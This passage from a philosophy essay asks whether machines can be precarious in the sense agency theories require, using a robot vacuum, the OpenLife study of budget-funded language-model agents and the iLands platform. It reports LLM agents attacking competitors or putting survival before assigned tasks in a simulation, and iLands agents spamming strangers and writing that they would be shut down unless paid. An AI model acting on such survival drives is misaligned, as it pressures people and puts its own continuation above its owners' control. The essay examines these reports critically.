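A low score does not by itself stop any of the processes that make up the robot, so a penalty does not make the robot precarious in the required sense. A designer can add a rule that switches the robot off when its score is too low, but the robot then stops because of the rule. Unlike a cell's need for a membrane, the rule can be deleted, and the robot then carries on as before.

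Precariousness can be genuine even when it is designed. If chemists gave a protocell a membrane that decayed quickly, the cell would fall apart unless it replaced the membrane. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness, along with embodiment and participation in language, as a condition that engineers can build into a system and inspect. This is reasonable, provided they check what the system's continued existence actually depends on.

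A real battery meets this test better than a stored number does. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock before its battery runs out needs the charge to run its computer, the computer to steer, and the steering to reach the dock. All three processes would stop if they were separated. The robot also corrects its drift towards a limit, an empty battery, before reaching it. It may therefore meet both the 2009 definition and Di Paolo's stricter condition, if they are read literally.

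The robot's ability to work again once charged may not show that a flat battery harms nothing, since a dried seed also does very little until somebody waters it. Requiring closure excludes the vacuum cleaner more securely, because the machine never repairs its motor or makes a new battery. Theorists who want to count machines without metabolism as agents have to accept the vacuum cleaner too, or explain what a qualifying machine would have that it lacks.

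### Software that pays for its own operation

Software can also depend on a supply it has to obtain. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents long-term memory, internet access and a budget. Every call to a model cost money, and the researchers treated an empty account as death. They let each agent run without an assigned task and reported on about twelve weeks of activity.

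The agents did adjust how they operated. At first one of them, sami, woke every five minutes at night and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that wakes less often to save money changes its exchange with its surroundings in a way that could help keep it running, which is roughly what asymmetry requires.

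The agents did not support themselves, however. Each started with $600, and none earned enough to continue before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first independent income came in mid-June, when a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' design and partly to phone checks and similar barriers that shut out non-human users online. They also found that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much worse at finding the problems that affect its own persistence. Jaeger and colleagues would expect this, although it may only reflect how engineers have trained and assembled such systems so far.

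The signs of a drive to persist are hard to interpret. The original software told the agents that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. An earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), put language-model agents in a world of scarce resources, where some attacked competitors or put survival before an assigned task. The paper suggests that sufficiently autonomous agents may have survival imperatives of their own. But models learn from text by people who fear death, so they may produce such behaviour without being precarious.

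A commercial service called iLands has tried something similar on a much larger scale. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, called its units of credit, or tokens, the agents' "metabolism" in a post reproduced by Smith (2026). A thousand tokens cost about a dollar. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so without income they would last 13 to 43 days. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents in the post, and by 23 October 2026 iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* listed 77,508 active ones.

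Many of these agents sent strangers unsolicited offers of paid work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes pitches for research at around $25. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some way. Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) reports that some agents wrote that they would be shut down unless they were paid.

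Tang's account is less dramatic. An agent with no tokens enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover, and only 173 agents had entered it at the time of his post. The company was also covering much of the computing cost. The electricity is a real expense, but whether an agent runs out of tokens depends on how much of the bill the company passes on. The owner can also change the terms, as the OpenLife researchers did when they replaced the original budget with an allowance and the agents carried on.

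An agent that covered its costs would be a more serious candidate. Its work would earn money, which would pay for the computation it needed to do more work. Without a subsidy from its owner, each of these activities would depend on the others, as they do in a company. The agent might then meet the 2009 definition, particularly if it cut its spending or looked for new customers when its balance fell. It would still rent its hardware and language model from other people, so it would have neither closure of constraints nor a metabolism. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis for OpenLife, whose agents did not yet cover their costs.
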